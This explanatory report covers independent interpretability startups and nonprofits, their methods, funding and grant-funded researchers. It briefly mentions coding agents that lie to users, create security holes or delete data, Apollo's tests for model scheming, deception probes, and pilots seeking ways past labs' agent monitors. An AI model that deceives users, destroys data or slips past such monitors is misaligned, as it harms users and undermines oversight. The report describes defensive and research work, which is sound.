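# Independent interpretability organisations: startups and nonprofits between frontier labs and universities

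## The organisations and the ideas they work with

Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a trained AI model between the question and the answer. Engineers build a language model by setting up a network of simple arithmetic units and letting a training procedure adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network predicts text well. They don't write the model's behaviour line by line. In *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that researchers know the trained network's mathematics exactly but still cannot say why it produces the behaviour they see. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that looks for the explanation in the network's computations.

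Most of this research comes from universities and from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2020, a third group has emerged, made up of startups and nonprofits that do interpretability research but belong to neither. In this report, "independent organisation" means a member of this third group.

### One sentence about Dallas

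A competent model completes the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, as a person would, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have learned the whole association from its training text. The answer is the same either way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found the middle step inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, then found a comparable step inside Llama 3.1 8B, a model that Meta lets anyone download.

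Llama turns each word of the sentence into a list of numbers and passes the lists through 32 layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. These numbers are called *activations*. Unlike the parameters, which stay fixed from one prompt to the next, the activations change with every word, so a researcher who wants to know how the model processes "Dallas" looks at the activations at that word.

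A *neuron* is one unit inside the network, and its activation is a single number. Each layer of this Llama model has 14,336 neurons. Arora and Wu's team found small groups of them that carry out the step from a city to its state. Many neurons, however, respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. This is a long-standing problem for interpretability, which would largely be a matter of labelling neurons if each had a single role. The standard example is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cats and cars. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, now disputes this example, arguing that the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

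Because single neurons seemed hard to interpret, researchers turned to *features*. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as "Texas". The pattern may involve hundreds of neurons, each contributing a little, and the same neurons may belong to many other patterns. This lets a network hold more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few are active at once.

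The usual instrument for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes a list of activations x and computes a much longer list f:

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a table of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and g is a simple function that, in the classic version, turns negative numbers into zero. A second table of weights then tries to rebuild x from f. Training rewards the network for rebuilding x accurately and for keeping nearly all of f at zero, so each list of activations is rebuilt as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For Llama, Arora and Wu's team used dictionaries eight times as long as the lists of activations. One of the few entries above zero at the word "Dallas" might also be active on "Houston" and "the Alamo", and a person (or another model) reading such examples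 would label it "Texas". Nobody has to specify Texas in advance. The rebuilt activations never quite match the originals, and what the dictionary misses may matter to the model's answer.

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a model that together carry out one piece of a task. In the Dallas sentence, "Dallas" activates "Texas", the word "capital" activates something like "name a capital city", and both make the model more likely to output "Austin". A diagram of these connections is a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing the model's internal activity. When Lindsey's team suppressed the Texas features and put California features in their place, the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

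There is also a way to score a circuit. Arora and colleagues set every part of the network outside the circuit C to its average activation and measured how far the model still preferred the right word to the wrong one. If m stands for that preference, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that all the parts under study sit at their averages. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. A companion score, completeness, knocks out the circuit and keeps everything else, and there the ideal is 0. On an easier task than Dallas, making the verb agree with its subject ("The parents are", not "is"), about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores.

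A *probe* is much simpler than any of these methods. A researcher collects the activations for a few hundred city names, labels each city as Texan or not, and fits a set of weights that separates the two groups. The probe can then score a new prompt's activations for the presence of Texas. Developers who want to watch for deception can train a probe on honest and dishonest answers in the same way. A probe finds only what its maker thought to look for, but when researchers know what they want to find, methods that learn from labelled examples often do better than sparse autoencoders, as Arora's team also acknowledge. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but researchers have to intervene, as in the California example, to show that the model uses it.

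### Who can look inside

All six ideas require access to the model's activations. Someone who asks Claude the Dallas question through the public interface sees only the answer, "Austin". *White-box access* is permission to read a model's parameters or activations as well as its answers. Frontier labs have this access to their own models. Everyone else can use *open-weight models* such as Llama, whose trained parameters anyone can download and inspect.

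Meta publishes Llama's weights but not its training text or intermediate versions, so an outsider can find the Texas step in the finished model but can't tell when in training it appeared. Few models come with these records. One exception is the Pythia suite from the nonprofit EleutherAI, which released the intermediate versions and the order of the training data.

The labs hold the strongest models, the records of how they made them, and far more computing power than anyone else in the field. Universities have a supply of doctoral students, who can spend years on a question that leads to no product, and a career system that rewards publication. They mostly lack access to the best models, which makes it harder to tell whether findings made outside the labs apply to those models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the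 forum LessWrong, praised Goodfire's recent work on single neurons but regretted that nobody outside the labs can tell whether the techniques apply to lab models with unpublished designs. The writer thought it fairly reasonable to expect that some of them do.

Some researchers belong to more than one of these groups, and the groups also publish together. Arora and Wu both list two affiliations, Stanford University and the nonprofit Transluce. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which lists the field's unsolved problems, has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from MIT, Harvard and Tel Aviv University, and from several small organisations, including Apollo Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire, FAR.AI, Decode Research and Timaeus.

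### The organisations

| Organisation | Founded | Legal form | Approximate size | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | June 2024 | Public benefit corporation | 40 to 60 staff | Interpretability tools and research for companies and scientific institutes |
| Transluce | Launched October 2024 | Nonprofit | 29 reports and posts by November 2026 | AI systems that analyse other AI systems; public evaluations |
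| EleutherAI | July 2020, as an online community | Nonprofit since early 2023 | 15 full- and part-time staff, about a dozen volunteers | Open models, data and research |
| Apollo Research | May 2023 | Public benefit corporation since January 2026 | About 36 staff | Testing models for covert pursuit of their own goals; monitoring software |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | Nonprofit | – | AI safety research, some of it on interpretability |
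| Neuronpedia | 2023 | – | – | Public website for browsing features and circuits |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also binds it to a stated public purpose.

These headcounts are rough. TrueUp, a job-market tracker, counted 40 people at Goodfire in the middle of 2026, while the job board Simplify listed the company as having 51 to 200. The figure for Apollo Research comes from the names on its *About* page. The share of staff who work on interpretability also varies a good deal. Goodfire does little besides interpretability. EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists three people on its interpretability team. *The view from 30,000 feet*, which announced the institute's incorporation in 2023, reported more than twenty full-time contributors, and the institute has since become smaller. Apollo mainly does evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do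 or tends to do, and interpretability is one of several methods it uses. Even on generous assumptions, Goodfire, Apollo and EleutherAI together employ little more than a hundred people, and many of them do not work on interpretability.

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire. Ho and Balsam had worked together at a recruitment startup, and McGrath had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team. Contrary Research, an investor's research site, gives this history and lists smaller interpretability companies as of 2025. Tilde sold interpretability as a way to improve models, Reticular worked on protein models, and Wisent built guardrails that read a model's activations. Transluce grew out of academic work by Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley and Sarah Schwettmann at MIT.

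### Tools, inspection and open research

The independent organisations have settled into three niches, and most of them occupy more than one.

Some of these organisations make tools. Methods in research papers usually need a lot of work before engineers can use them, and Goodfire began as an attempt to do that work. Its 2024 preview, *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, put a chat window on top of a sparse autoencoder. Its first product, Ember, followed in December of that year and let customers search the features of Llama models and turn them up or down. Transluce released a free counterpart, Monitor, which works on groups of neurons. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' opening letter, a user describes asking Llama how many times the letter r occurs in "berry". The model said zero. Monitor showed active neurons related to Indian cities and currency (the rupee is abbreviated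 to Rs), and when the user suppressed them, the model correctly answered two. One repaired prompt doesn't show that these neurons cause such errors in general, but it does show that an outsider could do in an afternoon what had recently taken a research team. Neuronpedia hosts autoencoders from OpenAI, Alibaba, Fudan University, Goodfire and individual researchers in one place.

The second niche is inspection, in which an outside organisation examines a developer's models and reports on them. The case for it is that developers have a conflict of interest when they assess their own models. In an appeal to donors, Transluce argued that most analysis of AI systems happens in private at the companies that sell them, and that society can't let developers "grade their own homework". How much an inspector can find depends on access. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished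 model come too late to catch problems that arise earlier in development, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a trial in which outside evaluators spend a period working within the company's premises and systems. The trial gives staff from Apollo, Goodfire, Transluce and the evaluator METR something close to the access Apollo had called for.

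The third niche is open research, which anyone can read, rerun and build on. EleutherAI is the oldest example. It started as a chat server for people who wanted to recreate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. EleutherAI later said this was because researchers needed hands-on access to such models, which at the time meant training them. Once other organisations were releasing good open models, it went back to the studies it had wanted the models for. It and FAR.AI are now partners in a programme on the safety of open-weight models.

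### More hands, or different work

Work on the Dallas sentence can support either the view that these organisations change who does what in the field or the view that they only add more researchers. Anthropic traced the sentence first, in March 2025, on its own model and with its own tools. Transluce and Stanford published their version eight months later, on a weaker model that anyone could download. Their study repeated what a lab had already done, but it worked directly on neurons, without first training a dictionary. They also put their code online. These changes make the experiment affordable for people who could never have run the original.

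Independent organisations would be useful even if they only added more researchers to the field. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on LessWrong, cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to make sense of the circuit for a single prompt, and a model in use answers many millions of prompts a day. The division of labour would change if labs left outsiders a task they used to do themselves, or if outsiders did work that labs can't credibly do, such as judging whether their own models are safe. There are early signs that labs are leaving some tasks to outsiders. Transluce says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use Docent, its tool for analysing the records that AI agents leave behind, and Anthropic used it in the safety analysis of Claude 4 before release.

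## Who pays for the work: funding rounds, grants and legal forms

How long these organisations can operate, and for whom they work, depends on who funds them. Goodfire has raised more than $200 million from investors, while Transluce received $6.9 million in its first seven months and EleutherAI about $2.8 million in one year. Apollo Research started with grants and added investors in January 2026.

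An organisation's legal form affects how much outsiders can learn about its funding. American charities must publish their income and spending in an annual tax return, Form 990, but they may withhold their donors' names. Private companies don't have to publish accounts. Goodfire and Apollo name their investors in their funding announcements but give no revenue figures there.

### Goodfire and its investors

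| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| Series A | April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures |
| Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital |

Several investors backed Goodfire in more than one round. Menlo invested in the seed round and then led the Series A. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names B Capital and Anthropic among the other Series A investors. Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026) lists five earlier backers who joined the Series B, including Lightspeed and Menlo. New investors in that round included DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

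Goodfire's three rounds add up to $207 million. Torrence's Bloomberg story, *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, put the total at $209 million. The difference may come from a small investment that Goodfire didn't announce.

The Series B valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. To work out what share of the company the new money bought, one has to know whether that figure already includes the $150 million (a post-money valuation) or not (a pre-money valuation). The company's own announcement, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, leaves this open. StartupIntros (2026), a funding database, lists the valuation as post-money, rounded to $1.3 billion. The wording in SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026), that the company is "now valued" at $1.25 billion, fits this reading. In that case

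share sold = 150 / 1,250 = 12%

and the remaining 88% was worth $1.1 billion on paper. If the valuation was pre-money after all, the share sold was 150 / 1,400, or 10.7%.

Goodfire offers what it calls a model design environment, a platform for examining models, changing their behaviour and monitoring them in use. It works closely with a few organisations and names the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners, but this doesn't show how much any of them pays. SiliconANGLE describes the healthcare startup Prima Mente as one of Goodfire's first customers.

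### Apollo's change of legal form

Apollo began under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages money for a project that lacks charitable status. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave it $1,535,480 in June 2023 for startup costs, with a focus on interpretability and detecting deception (*Apollo Research*). Apollo was later one of 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million from the AI Safety Fund, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Its project was to build "black box" monitors, which work without access to a model's activations, to detect scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of its own goals.

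On 20 January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving its sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would find it hard to keep up, but gave no figures for the demand. It also said that safety tools had fallen so far behind the risks that catching up would take a much larger organisation. In the longer run, Apollo expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it. Much of the argument is about capital, since a nonprofit can charge for its services but can't sell shares to pay for growth before the customers arrive.

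The new company has a separate product team, while its researchers still test models for frontier labs and run joint projects with them. To pay for the product, Apollo raised a seed round led by the venture firm 50Y. It didn't disclose the sum but said investors had offered more than it took. One investor, Juniper Ventures, has also invested in Goodfire. Philanthropy still covers part of Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

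A change like this is awkward because donors paid for research that shareholders would then own. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price, which Apollo didn't disclose. The nonprofit's remaining money is to go to its original mission, for example to the science of scheming. Apollo also said it had raised the possibility publicly in 2023 and had been open about it with the foundations that funded it.

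To protect its mission, Apollo has reserved board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts of AI progress. One of the board's three seats is a mission seat, and the sixth would be another if the board grows that large. Mission directors therefore hold a third of the votes now and would hold a third on a board of six, but only one vote on a board of four or five. Apollo hasn't announced a veto for them or explained who appoints and dismisses them, though it is still working on further safeguards. For now, one director may argue for the mission at the investors' expense, but the other two can outvote that director.

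### Watcher

Four weeks after the change, Apollo introduced its product, Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI coding agents. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), a joint announcement with the networking company Tailscale, describes the problem Watcher is meant to solve: coding agents sometimes lie to their users, create security holes or delete data, and a company that runs hundreds of them can't check every line of code by hand.

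Apollo Research's Watcher scores each action before an AI agent carries it out and blocks dangerous ones, such as leaking a password or pushing code to a public site. Apollo offers a free version and sells an enterprise version to larger companies. According to *Watcher is now self-serve*, the default settings are based on Apollo's research on tens of thousands of recorded agent runs and more than 40 kinds of failure. In *Announcing Watcher Live*, Apollo reports that the tool catches 93% of high-severity failures and raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless actions, while adding 3 to 5% to the cost of running the agent. These are Apollo's own figures for a product it sells. Even if they are accurate, Watcher misses 7% of high-severity failures, and an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day could set off several false alarms.

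Apollo's main product works with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. It is not an interpretability tool, because it has no white-box access to the models behind the agents and can assess the agents only by what they do.

Both labs also make their own monitors. Anthropic's auto mode decides whether to allow or block an agent's next action, which is very close to what Watcher does. According to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, Apollo ran a pilot with each lab in 2026 to look for ways past that lab's monitor, and it is helping OpenAI fix the weaknesses it found. Apollo therefore tests and helps improve products that compete with its own. In October, Apollo announced that it would shift from this kind of outside testing to embedded evaluations, like those OpenAI began the next month.

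### Transluce and EleutherAI

Transluce's first tax return covers 29 May to 31 December 2024. Siviq, a site that republishes such returns, shows revenue of $6,909,526, of which $6,870,000 came from donations, nearly all the rest from interest, and none from services. Transluce spent $1,695,493, a little under half of it on pay and benefits for seven staff and 28% on information technology. At that rate, the $5.2 million left at the end of the year would have lasted nearly two years, or less if Transluce grew. Goodfire's Series B would have covered the same rate of spending for more than fifty years.

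The return doesn't name the donors. To show that they have broad public support, charities must report how far each private donor's gifts exceed 2% of total support, which was about $138,000 for Transluce. This excludes gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities. Transluce reported an excess of $161,901. Adding the threshold gives exactly $300,000, so there was probably one private gift of that size. If so, the other $6.57 million came from publicly supported charities, governments, or private donors who each gave less than about $138,000. It would have taken at least 48 such private donors to give that much, so charities probably supplied most of it. Some of these charities may have been passing on money from individuals, since donors often give through funds that a charity manages for them.

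The figures for EleutherAI are less detailed. Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile on an accounting company's site, gives revenue of $2.8 million and assets of $845,000 but no year. According to Siviq, EleutherAI has almost no debt, and its assets have grown faster than those of most similar nonprofits. If EleutherAI spends roughly what it takes in, its assets would cover less than four months of spending.

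EleutherAI is probably less fragile than its Form 990 revenue suggests, because the form doesn't count donated labour or the free use of equipment as revenue. EleutherAI has long relied on both. Companies donated much of the computing power for its early language models, and volunteers still work alongside its staff. It still runs its projects mainly through a public server on the chat platform Discord, where outsiders can join in. An organisation that paid market rates for the labour and computing power would need a larger budget to do the same work.

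### What each organisation has to deliver

Goodfire's investors need it to become worth much more than $1.25 billion. Venture investors make their return when someone buys their shares for more than they paid, usually because another company acquires the startup or it goes public. Publishing papers or earning a modest profit is not enough. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported a possible acquisition in November 2026. A sale at $5 billion would have been worth four times what the Series B investors paid, if they still held the same share. It would also have made Goodfire part of a frontier lab, an outcome that can count as a success for a company with this kind of funding even though it ends the company's independence.

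Apollo has investors to satisfy too, and its most direct way to do so is to sell Watcher, its monitor for agents. Apollo has to persuade companies to pay for Watcher when agent developers supply their own monitors. Its best argument is probably the general case for outside inspection. A customer that uses agents from several developers might also prefer one monitor for all of them. If Watcher fails, Apollo could fall back on evaluations and grants, but it would have to explain to its investors why it should remain a company.

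Transluce has no investors expecting a return, so it can afford to give its tools away, and a useful result counts as a success even if nobody would pay for it. But it has to persuade donors again every year or two, and grantmakers can change their priorities for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Large contracts from frontier labs would make its income more secure, but they would also make it harder to ask donors for support as a public watchdog.

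EleutherAI needs the least money to survive in some form, since it started as an online community. It must offer work that people want to join and produce results that attract small grants and offers of computing power. But volunteers can leave without notice, and a company that lends computers can take them back, so it is hard for EleutherAI to promise a lab or a government a finished evaluation by a certain date.

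### Money and the choice of research questions

Financial records can't show whether the money changed what these organisations study, but Goodfire's plans did change as it raised more. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, presented interpretability as a way for developers to debug finished models and avoid some expensive retraining. The Series A announcement was about Ember. In the Series B announcement, Goodfire doesn't mention Ember, says it is putting more effort into training, and lists scientific discovery as one of its two main uses. Investors may have wanted a bigger market than debugging tools, but it is just as possible that the researchers first got interesting results in biology and training, then found investors who liked them. In the same announcement, Goodfire says it had already found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, which fits the second explanation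 but doesn't rule out the first.

Apollo's first large grant was partly for interpretability, but the product its investors now fund doesn't use any. It isn't clear that investors caused this change, because the AI Safety Fund's grant also paid for monitors that don't look inside the model. Lack of access to the labs' activations could explain both the product and the monitors.

Transluce reported no donor restrictions on the money it held at the end of 2024, so it could legally spend all of it on any research it chose. But an organisation that hopes for a second grant has reason to consider what the donor wants. Better evidence of funders' influence would be a dated list of the projects each organisation considered and dropped, or the conditions in its grant letters and shareholder agreements, but organisations rarely publish either.

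## Researchers funded by grants outside any organisation

Some interpretability researchers have no employer and live on grants that mostly last a year or less. They publish their results online. The software libraries TransformerLens and SAELens and the website Neuronpedia all began as the work of such people, and researchers at startups, universities and frontier labs now use them.

### Three funders

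The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 to 2026, worth just under $35 million, according to its parent organisation, EA Funds. That is about $42,000 per grant across all the fund's topics, and the total is less than Goodfire raised in its Series A. From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, accepted 37% of applications and took a median of 29 days to reply (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). EA Funds is now closing the fund and has started a new one, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million, which is roughly what the old fund spent every six weeks in 2022 and early 2023.

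Manifund is a website where applicants publicly post their plans and budgets. Much of its money goes through "regrantors", individuals who each get a budget and decide alone how to spend it. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and that many of the best have been lab employees. One regrantor, Neel Nanda, leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His recent grants include $5,400 for interpretability research in spring 2026 and $15,000 for a project running from February to June.

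Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, pays for people to enter the field through its *Career development and transition funding*, which is open to applicants at any career stage and in any country. One of its examples is a physics PhD who spends six months learning machine learning and trying out interpretability projects. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a short budget and a CV. They must explain how the grant would lead to useful work and why they can't get the money elsewhere. Coefficient Giving aims to review proposals within six weeks. Recipients must report any other income during the grant, and the funder may then change the amount or the period.

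Grants to individuals vary a good deal. The table includes two from the records of the ARM Fund, an AI safety grantmaker, listed as *Arthur Conmy* and *Alexander Turner*. Logan Smith's stipend appears in a Long-Term Future Fund payout report, and Bryce Meyer's stipend appears in Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*.

| Recipient or project | Record | Sum | Period | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
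| Bryce Meyer, work on TransformerLens | Manifund | $10,000 | 2 months | $5,000 |
| Logan Smith, tools for alignment research | Long-Term Future Fund | $40,000 | 6 months | $6,700 |
| Arthur Conmy, research with Nanda | ARM Fund | $52,000 | 6 months | $8,700 |
| Research to improve sparse autoencoders | Manifund | $55,000 | 4 to 6 months | $9,200 to $13,800 |
| Alexander Turner, reinforcement learning | ARM Fund | $220,000 | 12 months | $18,300 |

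The ARM Fund justified Turner's rate by pointing to what he could earn in the private sector. Recipients usually pay their own taxes and insurance out of these sums, so they aren't equivalent to salaries. Funders also look closely at an applicant's past work. Turner had a doctorate and published results. Conmy had co-written a well-known paper on circuits and would work with Nanda, who had already mentored other junior researchers successfully.

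### TransformerLens and SAELens

TransformerLens lets researchers read and change the activations of an open-weight model while it runs. It adds "hooks", points in the network where a researcher's own code can copy or overwrite activations. This lets researchers try an intervention like the swap of Texas for California without rewriting the model's software.

Nanda created the TransformerLens library. Open Philanthropy gave him $70,000 for independent interpretability research, and he later joined DeepMind. By the spring of 2024, many outside contributions had gone unanswered for a long time. Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher, asked the software engineer Bryce Meyer to take over. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer describes starting part-time that April and merging about 30 contributions from some 20 people in the first month.

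Volunteers had to rewrite each new model design inside TransformerLens before anyone could use the library to study it, and they couldn't keep up. In 2025 Meyer applied to Manifund for money to build an adapter that would work with the original model code. Nanda gave $13,000, which covered two months of Meyer's time and $3,000 for an assistant. Nanda disclosed that he had created the library and that some of his own projects would benefit. One supporter of the application counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, METR and Apollo Research.

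Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had worked with Meyer before, became the main maintainer of TransformerLens in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. The adapter came out in April. Larson (2026) says in *TransformerLens 3.0* that it supports 48 model designs and 9,000 models.

Bloom had worked with biomedical data at a software company, and by July 2023 he had been doing independent research for six months. Manifund gave him $25,000, which paid for six more. He studied how small models that act in simple grid worlds represent their goals. In his progress report on Manifund, he describes several failed attempts before he and Jay Bailey found and manipulated some of these representations. He then studied spelling in a language model with Matthew Watkins. When they deleted a letter from the model's representation of a word, the model tended to give a later letter of the same word.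 Bloom wrote that he couldn't claim to have advanced the field much.

Bloom asked his two main funders whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders, and they agreed. He wrote his own software for training them while Nanda supervised him through MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. This software became SAELens, which can also load sparse autoencoders that others have trained. Bloom later worked with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a large public set of sparse autoencoders, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

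SAELens now belongs to Decode Research, the small organisation that also runs Neuronpedia. By late 2025, about 1,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked the library, and Decode Research's GitHub page for it listed 196 copies. Bookmarks are a rough measure of use, because people can bookmark software without using it, or the reverse. David Chanin is the active developer. According to Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, Nanda invited Chanin to apply for funding after Curt Tigges, Decode's main researcher, left. Chanin's grant was $6,800.

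### How Neuronpedia came to host the labs' tools

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023. The first version was a game in which players wrote explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Lin used data and code that OpenAI had published and informal advice from William Saunders. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes the game's collectibles, leaderboards and item shop. Players sent in more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

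The game answered only one narrow research question, though. In early 2024 Bloom put about 294,000 features from his sparse autoencoders on the site, and Lin took his suggestion to drop the game and turn Neuronpedia into a reference work for researchers. Each feature has a page with the passages that activate it most strongly, a label written by a language model and a box where visitors can test their own text.

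DeepMind's Gemma Scope was a much bigger job, for which Decode planned to make 40 million such pages with automatic labels. Decode applied for a grant to cover the computing. Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* shows that Nanda suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. Charitable money was therefore helping to publish a lab's research at the suggestion of one of its employees. The results were free for anyone to use, but DeepMind could presumably have paid for the computing itself.

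The first collaboration with Anthropic followed in 2025 and built on the method Anthropic had used for the Dallas sentence, which produces circuit diagrams called *attribution graphs*. In May, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making these graphs. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project together with Decode Research, and Neuronpedia hosted the interactive version, where users could type in a sentence and get a graph within seconds. Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) reported that users had made almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June and that Neuronpedia had recently handled a record 100,000 automated requests in a day.

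These graphs came from Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and used dictionaries from DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Visitors to the site could browse the graphs Anthropic had published for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they couldn't make new ones for that model.

In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced a collaboration with Anthropic and another with DeepMind (*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, 2026). In May, the site added Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English and back. Lin and Chanin (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that every user gets 120 free requests an hour, that researchers who ask can get higher limits, and that the translations are sometimes wrong.

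By the autumn of 2026, Neuronpedia offered more than five terabytes of data and listed Anthropic and several charitable funders among its supporters. According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), Decode Research operates the site under a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, and has no plans to make money from it. Neuronpedia began as one person's project and is now a small organisation, though it still depends on grants and on Lin's engineering.

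### Freedom and its price

Independent researchers can change direction quickly. Bloom only had to get two funders to agree before leaving his original topic. Logan Smith's stipend was for language-model tools to help alignment researchers, but he and his collaborators published one of the first papers on sparse autoencoders in language models. Bryce Cai, who received career funding from Coefficient Giving, had planned introductory projects on interpretability and other subjects. With the funder's support, he took an internship in biosecurity instead, and he now works in that field full-time. This flexibility suits people who are still finding out what they are good at, but it also means some grants for interpretability produce no interpretability research.

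Small grants can fund a lot of work, partly because the researchers bear some of the cost themselves. Lin's Manifund application, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, describes this in unusual detail. The regrantor Austin Chen gave him $2,500 for a working demo and estimated that the three to four weeks of engineering behind it would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. Chen liked the website but had little idea whether it would help AI safety. By February 2024 Lin had used up all his grants and was paying for the site himself while working more than 70 hours a week. He asked for $250,000 to run it for a year, including about $90,000 for taxes. The Long-Term Future Fund then gave him a grant, but he didn't say how large it was.

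Computing is a further expense. Bloom estimated that training one sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small took 12 hours at $3 an hour. A set of 12 therefore cost

12 × 12 × $3 = $432

before any repeat runs or analysis. GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and Bloom still thought that his earlier budget of $10,000 a year might be two to five times too low. Funders sometimes pay for computing separately. Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records, lists $45,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund for Yuxiao Li's interpretability research, $10,000 of it for computing.

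The harm from lacking a supervisor is harder to judge. Bloom attributed some of his early failures to wrong intuitions about how networks pack features, and other researchers told him that his slow progress might be a reason to change course. An experienced supervisor might have told him sooner. But the evidence for sparse autoencoders was new to everyone in 2023, and a supervisor with an older research programme might have kept him working on that instead. Bloom eventually found a supervisor through MATS, so researchers without an employer can still get supervision.

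Many grant-funded researchers who do well leave independent work. The Long-Term Future Fund (2024) believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers it had funded to work on sparse autoencoders. Nanda went to DeepMind and Bloom to a government institute. These are good outcomes for a funder that wants to start careers, and both men kept helping the projects they had left. The departures mainly hurt the tools, which need someone to maintain them for years. TransformerLens has changed its main maintainer twice since the start of 2024, and a two-month grant does little to keep the next one.

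### Lapsed and refused grants

Bloom's and Lin's outcomes are easy to find because their projects succeeded. Manifund presents both among its best early grants and argues that a few such successes can prove the value of the whole programme. Its main example is $143,000 for Timaeus, a research organisation that later merged with another and received a $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that its early stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting.

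This is a reasonable way to judge a set of risky grants, since one large success can make up for many failures. But the calculation measures how much money other funders later gave, not what the research found. It also doesn't show applicants how the typical grantee fares.

Many cases are missing. If the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37% of applications and made 327 grants, it turned down roughly 550 applications in the same 16 months. Of the grantees it funded, 52 asked it not to publish a report on their grant. The fund has also described applications that it narrowly accepted or rejected, but it fictionalised them, so nobody can check what became of the applicants.

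There are few records of what happens when grants run out. One exception is Cadenza Labs, a team of former MATS participants who sought funding on Manifund when their Long-Term Future Fund grant ended and raised $7,810, according to a record on Longterm Wiki. By Lin's budget, that would cover one person's living costs for just over a month.

Surveys have the same gap. Coefficient Giving's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% of respondents in 2023 named a programme or organisation the funder supported among the four main influences on their careers. The respondents were lab employees, staff of AI organisations and promising newcomers, so they probably included few people who had tried independent research for six months and gone back to their old jobs. Estimating a new applicant's chances would require tracing every recipient of an interpretability grant from a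 single year, including those who asked for no public report, and only the funders have the complete lists.

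## New methods for taking networks apart: weight components and single neurons

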